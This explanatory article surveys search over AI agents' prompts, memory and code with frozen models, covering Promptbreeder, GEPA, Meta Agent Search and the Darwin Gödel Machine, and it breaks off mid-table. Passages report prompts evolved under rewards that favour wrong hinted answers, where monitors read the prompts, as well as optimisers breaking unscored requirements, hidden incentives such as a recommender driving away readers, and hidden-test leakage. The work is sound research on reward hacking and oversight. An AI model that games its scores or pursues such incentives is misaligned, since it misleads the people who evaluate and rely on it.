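# Search over an AI agent's prompts, memory and code, scored by later results

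## Frozen models, scaffolds and stored text

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by reading the situation, choosing an action such as running a command or looking up an order, then reading the result and choosing again. Developers can improve an agent by training the model further, which changes the numbers inside it. They can also leave the model alone and change the text around it: its instructions, its notes, and the code that connects it to the outside world. People used to rewrite this text by hand, but now a program often produces variants, measures how well the agent performs with each, and keeps the ones that work well.

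### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on the input and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model is frozen if its weights do not change during the process being discussed. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, call language models "fundamentally static" because they cannot adapt their own weights to new tasks or new kinds of users. A frozen model also retains nothing between uses. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe it as a "stateless inference engine" that needs something persistent around it to act as an agent.

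That something is the scaffold, which Ren and colleagues divide into prompts (standing instructions), memory and the rules for reading and updating it, tools that the model can call, and control logic, which handles matters like scheduling and safety constraints. Many authors write "harness" instead. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) explains that some use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for the software that then executes it. In practice, agents keep reassembling their scaffolds as they run, so this distinction is hard to maintain.

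The same weights can behave very differently in different scaffolds. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long inputs, ran the model GPT-5.6-sol on its own and inside several existing scaffolds. On a task called Outlier Memo Detection, the model scored 44% alone, 10% inside the coding agent OpenCode, and 100% inside another coding agent, mini-swe-agent. But mini-swe-agent lowered the same model's score from 58% to 42% on a constraint-solving task, and no scaffold helped on every task. Weaker models tended to gain more. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, went from 0% alone to 38.5% in its best scaffold. Differences this large leave a lot of room for a search to find a better scaffold for a given model and task.

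### Sessions and what outlasts them

A session is one run of the agent on one task or conversation. During a session, the agent builds up a working state that consists of the conversation so far, intermediate plans and the results of tool calls. Ren and colleagues treat this state as ephemeral, because the system typically discards it when the task ends, and they separate it from the agent's lasting configuration. If the model is frozen, only stored text remains after a session, namely the prompts, notes and code kept in editable files.

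Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a clear example of this arrangement. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take in at one time. Knowledge carries over between sessions through instruction files that users write and notes that the agent writes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. The software loads both at the start of every conversation, so a correction made in one session can affect the next if it was saved to a file. Anthropic also warns in the documentation that the model treats these files as context, not as enforced configuration. A user who wants to block an action whatever the model decides has to install a hook, which is a piece of code. Stored notes and prompts therefore change what the model is likely to do, while stored code determines what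 the program around the model does.

Software can also tidy an agent's notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganizes the memory before later sessions use it. The developer can approve the changes first or have them applied automatically.

A simple invented case will make the rest easier to follow. Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent on a frozen model. Each conversation with a customer is one session, and at the end the customer gives a rating of one to five stars. The scaffold places a notes file in front of the model at the start of every conversation. The retailer has several versions of this file in use at once and assigns each incoming conversation to one of them:

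- Version A has a line about checking the order number before promising anything.
- Version B recommends offering a refund early.
- Version C has the agent finish by telling customers which details to have ready if they write again.

Every month the retailer's software drops the version with the lowest average rating and puts an edited copy of the best one in its place.

### How training assigns credit

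Training changes a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the model attempts tasks many times and receives a reward for each attempt, called an episode. The training program then computes a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight so that actions from well-rewarded episodes become more probable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that widely used methods give a pivotal choice of tool and a trivial bit of formatting the same credit if they occurred in the same episode. An action gets no credit for making the next episode go better, because rewards from later episodes don't reach it. *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, shows that at the last step of an episode, the coefficient that multiplies everything carried back from later steps becomes zero.

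How far credit reaches within an episode is also a choice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, contrast two objectives. Write r₁ for the reward that follows the present action, r₂ for the next one, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that maximizes the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

up to the end of the episode, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Myopic optimization maximizes r₁ alone, which amounts to setting γ to zero. The same word applies to longer units. If the retailer trained its model on the rating of each conversation separately, the training could be far-sighted within a conversation and still be myopic about the customer's next one. "Myopic" thus means optimized only for the result of the present step or session, and it is always worth asking which of the two an author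 has in mind.

Farquhar and colleagues say that myopic training removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create for multi-step schemes. They add that a model could still carry out such a scheme if it acquired the tendency in some other way.

### The outer search

A search over stored text runs outside the model and needs no gradient. It repeats four steps:

1. Propose: a proposer, usually a language model, writes a changed version of the stored text.
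2. Run: the agent, with the frozen model inside it, works through a set of tasks using that version.
3. Score: a scorer, which may be a test suite, another model acting as judge, or a crowd of customers, gives the version a number.
4. Keep: the search retains the version if its number is good enough, and the next round of proposals starts from what it has retained.

Promptbreeder, which evolves prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, are both built on this loop. Systems differ mainly in what proposes the changes and how good a change must be to be kept. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the frozen model as its own proposer. A program groups the agent's failed attempts at "held-in" tasks by cause, and the model suggests several small edits aimed at those causes. The agent then reruns the held-in tasks with each edit in place,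 along with "held-out" tasks whose records the proposer never sees. The system keeps an edit if it raises the pass rate on at least one set and lowers it on neither. On Terminal-Bench-2.0, a set of command-line tasks, this raised the pass rate of the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 15.1% to 36.0% on the held-in tasks and from 23.8% to 38.1% on the held-out ones. The held-out gain is evidence that the edits work beyond the failures that prompted them. However, the held-out pass rate was part of the rule for keeping edits, so a set of tasks that played no part in the selection would be a cleaner test.

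*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used such a set. A separate coding agent proposed the scaffolds, with access to the source code, scores and execution records of every earlier candidate but not to results from the final test. A typical run evaluated about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. The stated goal was to find the scaffold that gives a fixed model the highest expected reward over the tasks.

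A search that keeps whatever raises the score measures improvement against its starting point, so it can look more effective than it is if that starting point was broken. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports a search around a small frozen model tuned for longevity research. The search appeared to fix the model's poor performance, and the gain held up on a second portion of the data. Later audits found that the software had parsed none of the 556 rows under the starting configuration. A plain setting that the search had never tried did about as well as the winning one and used less than half as many tokens.

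Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, offer a compact notation for agents that change in this way. They write the agent as a bundle of components,

θ = (M, mem, 𝒯, W),

where M is the language model, mem the memory, 𝒯 the tools and W the workflow, meaning the arrangement of steps and model calls through which the agent does its work. Prompts have no letter of their own; Gao and colleagues, on whose formal account this one draws, group them with memory as context. On a task the agent produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from beginning to end, and receives feedback r. An update function f then yields the new components:

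θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Shao and colleagues allow f to change any component, the model included. With a frozen model M stays put, and the result is

θ′ = (M, mem′, 𝒯′, W′).

For the retailer, only mem changes. The trajectory is a transcript, the feedback is a star rating, and f is the monthly routine that discards one notes file and edits a copy of another. The formula simplifies the process, because a search that compares versions has to gather many transcripts and ratings before it makes one update. It also doesn't specify how long after a session the feedback may arrive or which version the feedback counts toward.

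### Influence, selection and aims

Stored text is meant to affect later sessions, and every line in the retailer's notes files does so, including one that somebody pasted in by mistake. A line can have an effect even if nobody selected it for that effect and no part of the system represents the effect.

Saying that a search keeps a piece of text because of its effect on later sessions is a stronger claim, because it requires the later results to count toward the score of the version that caused them. Suppose version C prepares customers for their next contact, and the advice works, so second conversations go faster and earn more stars. If the retailer's software sends returning customers back to version C, those extra stars raise C's average and help it survive. If the software assigns returning customers at random, the same extra stars are spread evenly across all the versions, and the advice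 gives C no edge. Version C might still survive under random assignment, perhaps because the same file contains a good line about delivery times, but the search would not have kept it for its effect on return visits.

Whether the model aims at later sessions is a separate question about how it chooses its actions. A model with such an aim would write a note because of the effects it expected the note to have, and would write something else if it expected different effects. Selection does not require such an aim, since even a proposer that swapped words at random could, given enough rounds and the right scoring, accumulate lines that affect future conversations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies a similar idea within the model, treating an AI's decisions as the product of cognitive patterns that gain and lose influence through selection.

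A model can also have an aim that nothing selected for. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might learn to want gold coins over all time, since that goal could score just as well within the ten minutes. Training would not have encouraged it to care about anything later, but would not have prevented it either. An outer search cannot instil an aim this way, because it does not change the weights, but it can keep a written instruction to pursue one.

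Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, define terms for cases between a system merely having an effect and aiming at it. An incentive for a behavior is present to the extent that the behavior would improve measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn to perform the behavior more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behavior. Their example is a system that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It could score better by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, so the incentive is present. A myopic learning algorithm can hide the incentive, and an outer loop that compares whole learners over a longer period can reveal it again. Even then, the system may not pursue it if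 working out which articles drive those readers away is too hard.

In the retailer example, the incentive to prepare customers for their next contact is present once doing so would raise the ratings that count. Training on one conversation at a time could hide this incentive from the model, but comparing notes files monthly could reveal it to the search if returning customers are sent back to the same version. "Pursued" still describes only behavior, so the agent can pursue the incentive by following version C's advice even if the model inside it aims only to answer the current customer.

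## Evolving prompts by test score

The prompt is the easiest part of a scaffold to search over, because a language model can write any number of variants and any set of questions with known answers can score them. An early method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), shows a model some questions with their answers, has it guess the instruction that would produce those answers, and keeps the guesses that score best. Its developers also tried feeding the best guesses back in for further rounds, but quality levelled off after about three, and they dropped the extra rounds. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) tries to get past that plateau with a varied population that includes both prompts and the instructions for varying them.

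### One generation of Promptbreeder

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units, each with two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model receives the task-prompts when it answers a question. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting the task-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt."

For example, for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the researchers supply one sentence telling the model to solve the problem and answer with a numeral. To make each starting task-prompt, the program joins this sentence to a mutation-prompt and a "thinking style" (such as "Let's think step by step"), both drawn at random from handwritten lists. The model's continuation of this text becomes the task-prompt.

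One generation then goes as follows:

1. The program sorts the 50 units into 25 random pairs.
2. The model answers a random batch of 100 training questions with each unit's prompts. It works on a question under the first task-prompt and gives its final answer under the second.
3. The share of correct answers becomes the unit's score.
4. The higher-scoring unit of each pair stays as it is. The program copies it, changes the copy, and writes the copy over the loser.

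Half of the population is new after the 25 contests. A full run took 1,000 to 2,000 of these scorings of 100 questions each, or 100,000 to 200,000 answered questions in total.

The standard way to change the copy uses the unit's own mutation-prompt, M. The program puts M in front of a task-prompt P and sends both to the model:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

Here the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. If M never changed, this would be an ordinary evolutionary search with a language model supplying the mutations. But Promptbreeder sometimes rewrites M too, with the help of a "hyper-mutation" prompt H:

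M′ = LLM(H + M)

H reads "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The program immediately applies M′ to the unit's task-prompt, so the next contest tests M′ through the task-prompt it produced. Fernando and colleagues call the system self-referential because it improves both its prompts and the way it improves them. The recursion stops at H, which people wrote and the search doesn't change.

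A mutation-prompt never appears in front of a test question, so it can't raise its unit's score directly. It spreads if it helps to write task-prompts that win, or if it happens to share a unit with a good task-prompt.

### Nine ways to write a variant

For each new copy, the program picks one of nine mutation operators with equal probability. They fall into five classes:

- Direct mutation writes a new task-prompt from the parent, as in the first formula, or from the task description alone. The second option helps when the population has drifted away from the task.
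- Estimation-of-distribution mutation shows the model a list of existing prompts and asks for another. The list holds the current population or the past champions in the unit's lineage. One version sorts the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that the order is best to worst, because the model otherwise stuck too closely to the last entry.
- Hypermutation writes a new mutation-prompt, from the old one or from scratch, and then uses it.
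- Lamarckian mutation gives the model a worked answer that turned out correct and asks what the instruction was.
- Crossover and context shuffling bring in a task-prompt from another unit, or replace some of the worked examples that units carry in one version of the system.

Two other methods from 2023, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) and EvoPrompt, vary prompts but don't evolve the instructions for varying them. OPRO uses a single complex mutation-prompt and scores the results on a small fixed set of problems, whereas Promptbreeder keeps drawing new batches. EvoPrompt uses fixed prompts for mutation and crossover, including one that asks for a mutation of the difference between two parent prompts. It also needs a starting population of prompts that people have tailored to the task.

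### What Promptbreeder achieved

Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K in 2023 with Google's PaLM 2-L as the frozen model and no worked examples in the prompt. OPRO had reached 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", and APE's prompt scored 77.9%. Promptbreeder's winning prompt was "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. On ETHOS, a hate-speech classification task, Promptbreeder produced two long prompts of definitions and criteria. They scored 89%, against 80% for a one-line handwritten prompt.

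How much the self-reference contributed is less clear. Fernando and colleagues removed components one at a time and reran the search with a population of 10 for 200 evaluations. Removing any of the self-referential parts usually made the results worse, and removing the varied rewrites of the task description at the start hurt most. The one exception was on GSM8K, where giving every unit the same initial mutation-prompt worked better than drawing them at random. Also on GSM8K, the operator that writes a new mutation-prompt from scratch led to a better-scoring offspring 42% of the time, compared with 12% for direct mutation.

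However, the evolved mutation-prompts are not very novel. The most successful one in a GSM8K run was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which is H almost word for word. The third most successful, about explaining the instruction to a child as a good teacher would, closely matches an entry in the handwritten starting list. In that run, the search seems to have been better at finding good existing handwritten instructions than at inventing new ones.

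The value of an operator also depends on what the task description leaves out. Lamarckian mutation had the lowest success rate on GSM8K, at 6.3%. But when the researchers cut the ETHOS description to "Solve the Problem", the full system scored 81.6%, compared with 64.6% without Lamarckian mutation. With so vague a description, the correct worked answers that Lamarckian mutation uses were the best remaining clue to the task.

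Fernando and colleagues note that Promptbreeder invents new ways of generating variants but not of evaluating them. The scoring rule comes from outside and stays the same throughout, as does the arrangement of two prompts in sequence. However it generates variants, the search still favors prompts that get more of the sampled questions right.

### GEPA: revising a prompt from its failures

Promptbreeder's operators mostly work without any explanation of why a prompt did badly, even though a failed run produces a lot of text, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any error messages. Ren and colleagues list some kinds of prompt search that learn from a numerical score and others that learn from written feedback. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which uses both.

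GEPA starts with a simple prompt for each model call in the system and divides the training questions into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, it takes a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs the system with it on a few questions from the feedback set. A proposer model reads the prompt, the record of each run, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler error or a list of failed criteria. It diagnoses what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same questions, GEPA tests it on the selection set and adds it to the pool.

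Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to improve several systems, including one that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search was one line requesting a query based on the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version takes up most of a page. It instructs the model to look for documents that the first search missed and to avoid paraphrasing the original question. In one of its examples, the summary contains the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

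GEPA could always revise the prompt with the highest average, but a search that does this tends to find one good strategy and spend the rest of its budget failing to improve on it. Its selection rule therefore treats each question separately. Write Sₖ(i) for the score of prompt k on selection question i. GEPA finds the highest score on each question,

s*(i) = maxₖ Sₖ(i),

and keeps the prompts that reach it on at least one question. It then removes any prompt that another one matches everywhere and beats somewhere. The survivors form the Pareto frontier in GEPA's name. GEPA draws one of them at random, with a probability proportional to the number of questions on which it has the top score.

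For example, suppose there are four questions. Prompt A solves the first three, B solves only the fourth, and C solves the first two. C drops out because A solves both of those questions and a third. A has the top score on three questions and B on one, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A greedy search would never revise B, even though only B solves the fourth question. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

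Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B. The average score rose from 48.84 to 61.28 with the Pareto rule, to 54.89 when the search always revised the best prompt, and to 53.95 when it kept the top four.

### How it compares with training the weights

The same researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system for each task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

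| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
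| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks and clearly lower on AIME. Agrawal and colleagues say that it used up to 35 times fewer runs, but this figure counts only the runs before the best prompt appeared. Over the total budget, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer. Most of its runs tested candidates on the selection set, and the proposer learned from only a small fraction of them.

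Weight training can still outperform prompt search if it runs long enough. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B until its reward stopped rising and also searched for prompts for the untrained model. In two of their three environments, no prompt fully matched the trained model, although training needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. They suggest that a single prompt can hold only a limited amount of information, and that a few large revisions explore less thoroughly than many small changes to the weights. GEPA's main advantage is therefore a large gain from few runs. It also works on models whose weights the user cannot change.

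### Tests from 2026

Later experiments confirm that GEPA can help a lot, but the gains vary by task. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tried it on two newer models that reason before answering. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek's score rose mainly because the scorer could read more of its answers, while Qwen solved more problems correctly. On HotpotQA, where GEPA had earlier shown its largest gains, neither model improved, and for Qwen the search returned the starting prompt.

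This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. In the original experiment, the system had to find the documents, and the evolved prompt included instructions on how to search. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs, including the two it needed, so a better prompt may have had little room to help.

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) questions whether reading the failures produces the gains. Chen built a control that works much like APE. It shows a model random examples, asks for a prompt, tests the prompt and keeps the best one so far, but never examines a failed run or revises an earlier prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, the control matched GEPA's average over six benchmarks using 1,761 runs per task, compared with GEPA's 3,936. GEPA was six points better on HotpotQA and also ahead on LiveBench-Math, while the control did better on instruction following and privacy. The comparison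 used a single random seed, and on HoVer the control was weak until Chen gave it about as many runs as GEPA.

The starting prompt seems to matter here as well. *ESPO* (2026) began with deliberately bad prompts that averaged 31.12% on seven datasets. Adding worked examples to them lowered the score slightly. GEPA reached 70.91%, and a new method that also reflects on errors reached 74.67%. Sampling and testing can therefore account for much of GEPA's success on simpler tasks, but reflection helps when the search starts from bad instructions or the task requires several steps of reasoning. *AdaGEPA* (2026) refines the reflective step by choosing feedback examples that target the current prompt's weaknesses instead of shuffling them at random.

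A search can also produce prompts that violate requirements the score leaves out. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that ran GEPA and two other optimizers on tasks whose prompts also asked for things like a particular output format and valid citations. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Most of this loss occurred because the new prompts led the model to reason before giving its answer in the required format, and a limit of 200 tokens cut off many responses before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the loss in content stayed below one point and accuracy rose further. The optimizers had found prompts that broke the output format, not ones that taught the model to cite badly, and the accuracy score didn't penalize the broken format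 enough to rule those prompts out.

### Reading an evolved prompt

Promptbreeder's winning prompts are ordinary text, but reading them often doesn't reveal what the search has found. One of the two task-prompts it evolved for addition and subtraction problems was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." In a run on English-to-German translation with worked examples, one prompt was a line of assembly code. Fernando and colleagues explain that in runs with worked examples, the examples dominate, so the task-prompts have less effect on the score and often drift into nonsense.

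A winning prompt can describe the wrong task. For a test of common sense, the researchers described the task as solving a multiple-choice math problem. This wording remained in both evolved prompts, which still scored 85.4%. Selecting prompts by score doesn't favor correcting a false statement unless the correction raises the score.

GEPA's prompts are much easier to read, because its proposer writes down lessons in plain language. Biddulph and Carroll tested this with scoring rules that rewarded bad behavior. In one environment, half of the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. Most of the prompts that often produced the bad behavior described it openly. A monitoring model caught it more reliably by reading these prompts than by reading the reasoning of models trained on the same rewards. In most of these runs, though, the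 researchers had asked the proposer to look for exploits, which probably made the prompts more explicit. They report that the advantage seems to hold without that request.

The effects of a readable prompt can still be hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while still stating the task correctly. The resulting prompt mixed the normal instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A reader could see that the trivia was irrelevant but would have had trouble predicting this failure.

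Another problem with long prompts is that many of their lines do nothing. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA on the prompt of a model that reviews tool calls. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens, while scores on two measures rose by 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points. Biddulph and Carroll removed segments of prompts and tested what was left to find out which instructions mattered. They could often shorten a prompt substantially without losing reward. Even a short prompt doesn't fully describe the agent's behavior, because it needs no instructions for habits the frozen model already has.

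### Transfer to other models and tasks

The best evidence on transfer between models comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who evolved prompts with Qwen3 8B and then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score on the six benchmarks rose by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts that GEPA had evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini. The gain was 27.67 points on HotpotQA but only 1.11 on LiveBench-Math. The transfer makes sense if the useful part of a prompt is task information that any capable model can use, such as what a second search should look for. A prompt like "SOLUTION" contains no such information, so there is less reason to expect it to work on another model.

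Improving results on new tasks is harder. With little training data, a revision can fit the few failures the proposer has read and lower performance on other examples. Choosing the top score from many attempts on a small set also makes the winner look better than it is. *MAGE* (2026) reports a severe case in which GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on the final test, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. A fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step mathematical reasoning scored 70.0% without any search.

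Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested how an evolved prompt performs when new tasks arrive after the search has finished. They ran GEPA on an agent's prompt for a set of hard command-line tasks, and the pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added tasks that the search had not seen, the evolved prompt scored 54.5% on the combined set, slightly below the original prompt's 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, organized as named lessons for individual tasks, and some of it appeared to hardcode details of those tasks. A second round of search that included the new tasks raised the pass rate on the combined set to 72.7%. The prompt grew to 195 lines and resembled a file of notes from experience.

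Wang and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing method, which did best in their comparison. The test was also small. Its percentages are consistent with 22 tasks attempted twice each, which would mean the evolved prompt succeeded on just one fewer attempt than the original. But the combined set includes the tasks on which the evolved prompt had already improved, so if that improvement held, the prompt must have done noticeably worse than the original on the new tasks.

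## Agents that rewrite their own code

Promptbreeder and GEPA change the wording of prompts but not the program around them. That program controls how often the agent calls the model, which tools the model can use and what happens when an attempt fails. The program is also text, so a search can vary it too. If the agent can write code, it can write the changes itself.

### Proof before change

The idea of a program that improves its own code is older than today's language models. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

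A Gödel machine starts with one program that interacts with its environment and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and the rewards it can receive. It aims to maximize a utility function u, typically the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of its lifetime.

The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites along with attempted proofs about them. Simplified, the statement it tries to prove is

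u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code).

Once the machine finds a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The proof doesn't need exact values. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the few steps needed to install the change.

This rule accounts for later rewrites as well as the immediate one. Keeping the current code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. The left-hand side includes everything the new code will do, including its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is globally optimal for the given utility function, as long as the axioms are consistent.

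The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. Some proofs would take too much time or memory, and others don't exist, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

In practice, almost no interesting change to an agent built on a language model can be proved beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training, and a tool designed for one setup can confuse the agent in another. Similarly, to prove that a new line in the notes file will raise ratings, the retailer from the earlier example would need axioms that predict how the model reacts to the line and how customers react to the model. It is much easier to try the line and look at the ratings.

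Replacing proof with testing loses certainty, and it also shortens the period over which a change is judged. A Gödel machine's utility function covers its whole future, while a benchmark measures only how well the current version performs. A version that scores well may not be a good starting point for later versions.

### Meta Agent Search

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, one of the first systems to search over entire agents written in code. It uses a "meta agent", a model prompted to program other agents. The researchers give the meta agent a framework of under 100 lines with basic functions, such as one for calling a model. The meta agent then writes each new agent as a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer, using any arrangement of prompts, model calls and tools.

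The search repeats four steps:

1. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores. At the start, the archive can hold handwritten designs, such as one in which several copies of a model debate the answer.
2. It describes an idea for a new agent, writes the code, and reviews the design twice to check that it is novel.
3. The program scores the new agent on validation questions. If the code produces errors, the meta agent gets up to five chances to fix it.
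4. The new agent enters the archive with its score.

Each search ran for 25 or 30 rounds, with GPT-4 designing agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. On MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages, the best agent scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best handwritten design and 30.6% for prompts optimized with OPRO. On reading comprehension, the best agent scored 79.4, compared with 65.8 for the best handwritten design. The gains on general knowledge and graduate-level science were only 3 to 4 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. Hu and colleagues suggest that these gains were small because GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer the questions, which a better arrangement of calls can't supply.

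The designs also worked on tasks and models other than those used in the search. An agent found on MGSM scored 69.5% on the GSM8K math problems, compared with 43.6% for the best handwritten design. On the visual puzzles of the ARC challenge, an agent found with GPT-3.5 scored 48.3% when it ran on Claude Sonnet, where the best handwritten design scored 39.3%.

The ARC run also suggests a reason to keep agents that don't score well. The ideas of collecting diverse feedback, having experts judge specific traits and simulating human feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. None led to a high score right away, but the best agent later combined all three. The meta agent stayed the same throughout, even as the agents it designed improved.

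### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine has no separate meta agent. The agent that solves coding tasks also edits the code, and the code it edits is its own. The search begins with one simple agent, which consists of a frozen model, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round then has five steps:

1. Choose a parent: the search draws an agent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
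2. Diagnose: the parent's logs from the benchmark serve as evidence for proposing one new feature.
3. Edit: the parent receives the proposal as a coding task and implements it in its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test: the child attempts benchmark tasks in stages.
5. Store: the child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A low score doesn't keep a child out of the archive, so most of the selection takes place when the search chooses parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, write out a very similar rule for a successor system. Each agent gets a weight

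w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the agent's score, n is its number of working children, and m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to w.

Suppose the three highest scores are 50%, 45% and 40%, so m is 45%. If the 50% agent already has four children, its weight is about 0.62 × 1/5, or 0.12. If the 40% agent has none, its weight is about 0.38, which makes it about three times as likely to be chosen despite its lower score. No weight is zero, so the search can return to any agent in the archive. Having children reduces an agent's chance of being chosen, whether those children score well or badly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later variant, chooses parents by how well their descendants perform.

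The diagnosis uses a handwritten prompt, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce in the 2026 paper. The prompt contains the agent's code, the log of one attempted task, the agent's solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. The instruction is to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not a fix for that task. Because the prompt includes the hidden tests, information about them could leak into the agent's design, even though the agent can't see them while it works on a task. Results on tasks not used in the search are therefore important.

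Testing in stages saves money on weak agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python code repositories, with each task checked by people for solvability, each child first attempts 10 tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

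### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 rounds, with one new agent per round, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, about the same as the best open-source agent whose result the SWE-bench team had reproduced. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The smaller gain on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, suggests that some of the improvement was specific to those 50 tasks.

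The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all edits to their own code and for the SWE-bench tasks, and o3-mini for the Polyglot tasks. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are useful for measuring what the search added but not what coding agents can do now.

The improvements were mostly sensible engineering. Agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. In the SWE-bench run, two of the final agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

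Zhang and colleagues tested the system's two main features by removing them one at a time. When the original agent did all the editing, as in Meta Agent Search, scores rose early and then levelled off. When the search had no archive and always edited the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system scored higher than both reduced versions on both benchmarks.

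The levelling-off suggests that the evolved agents had become better at editing agents as well as at solving benchmark tasks. But the search never measures editing ability directly. It relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks will also be better at improving its own code, because both involve programming.

The researchers then tried the evolved agents with other models and on the other benchmark:

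| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
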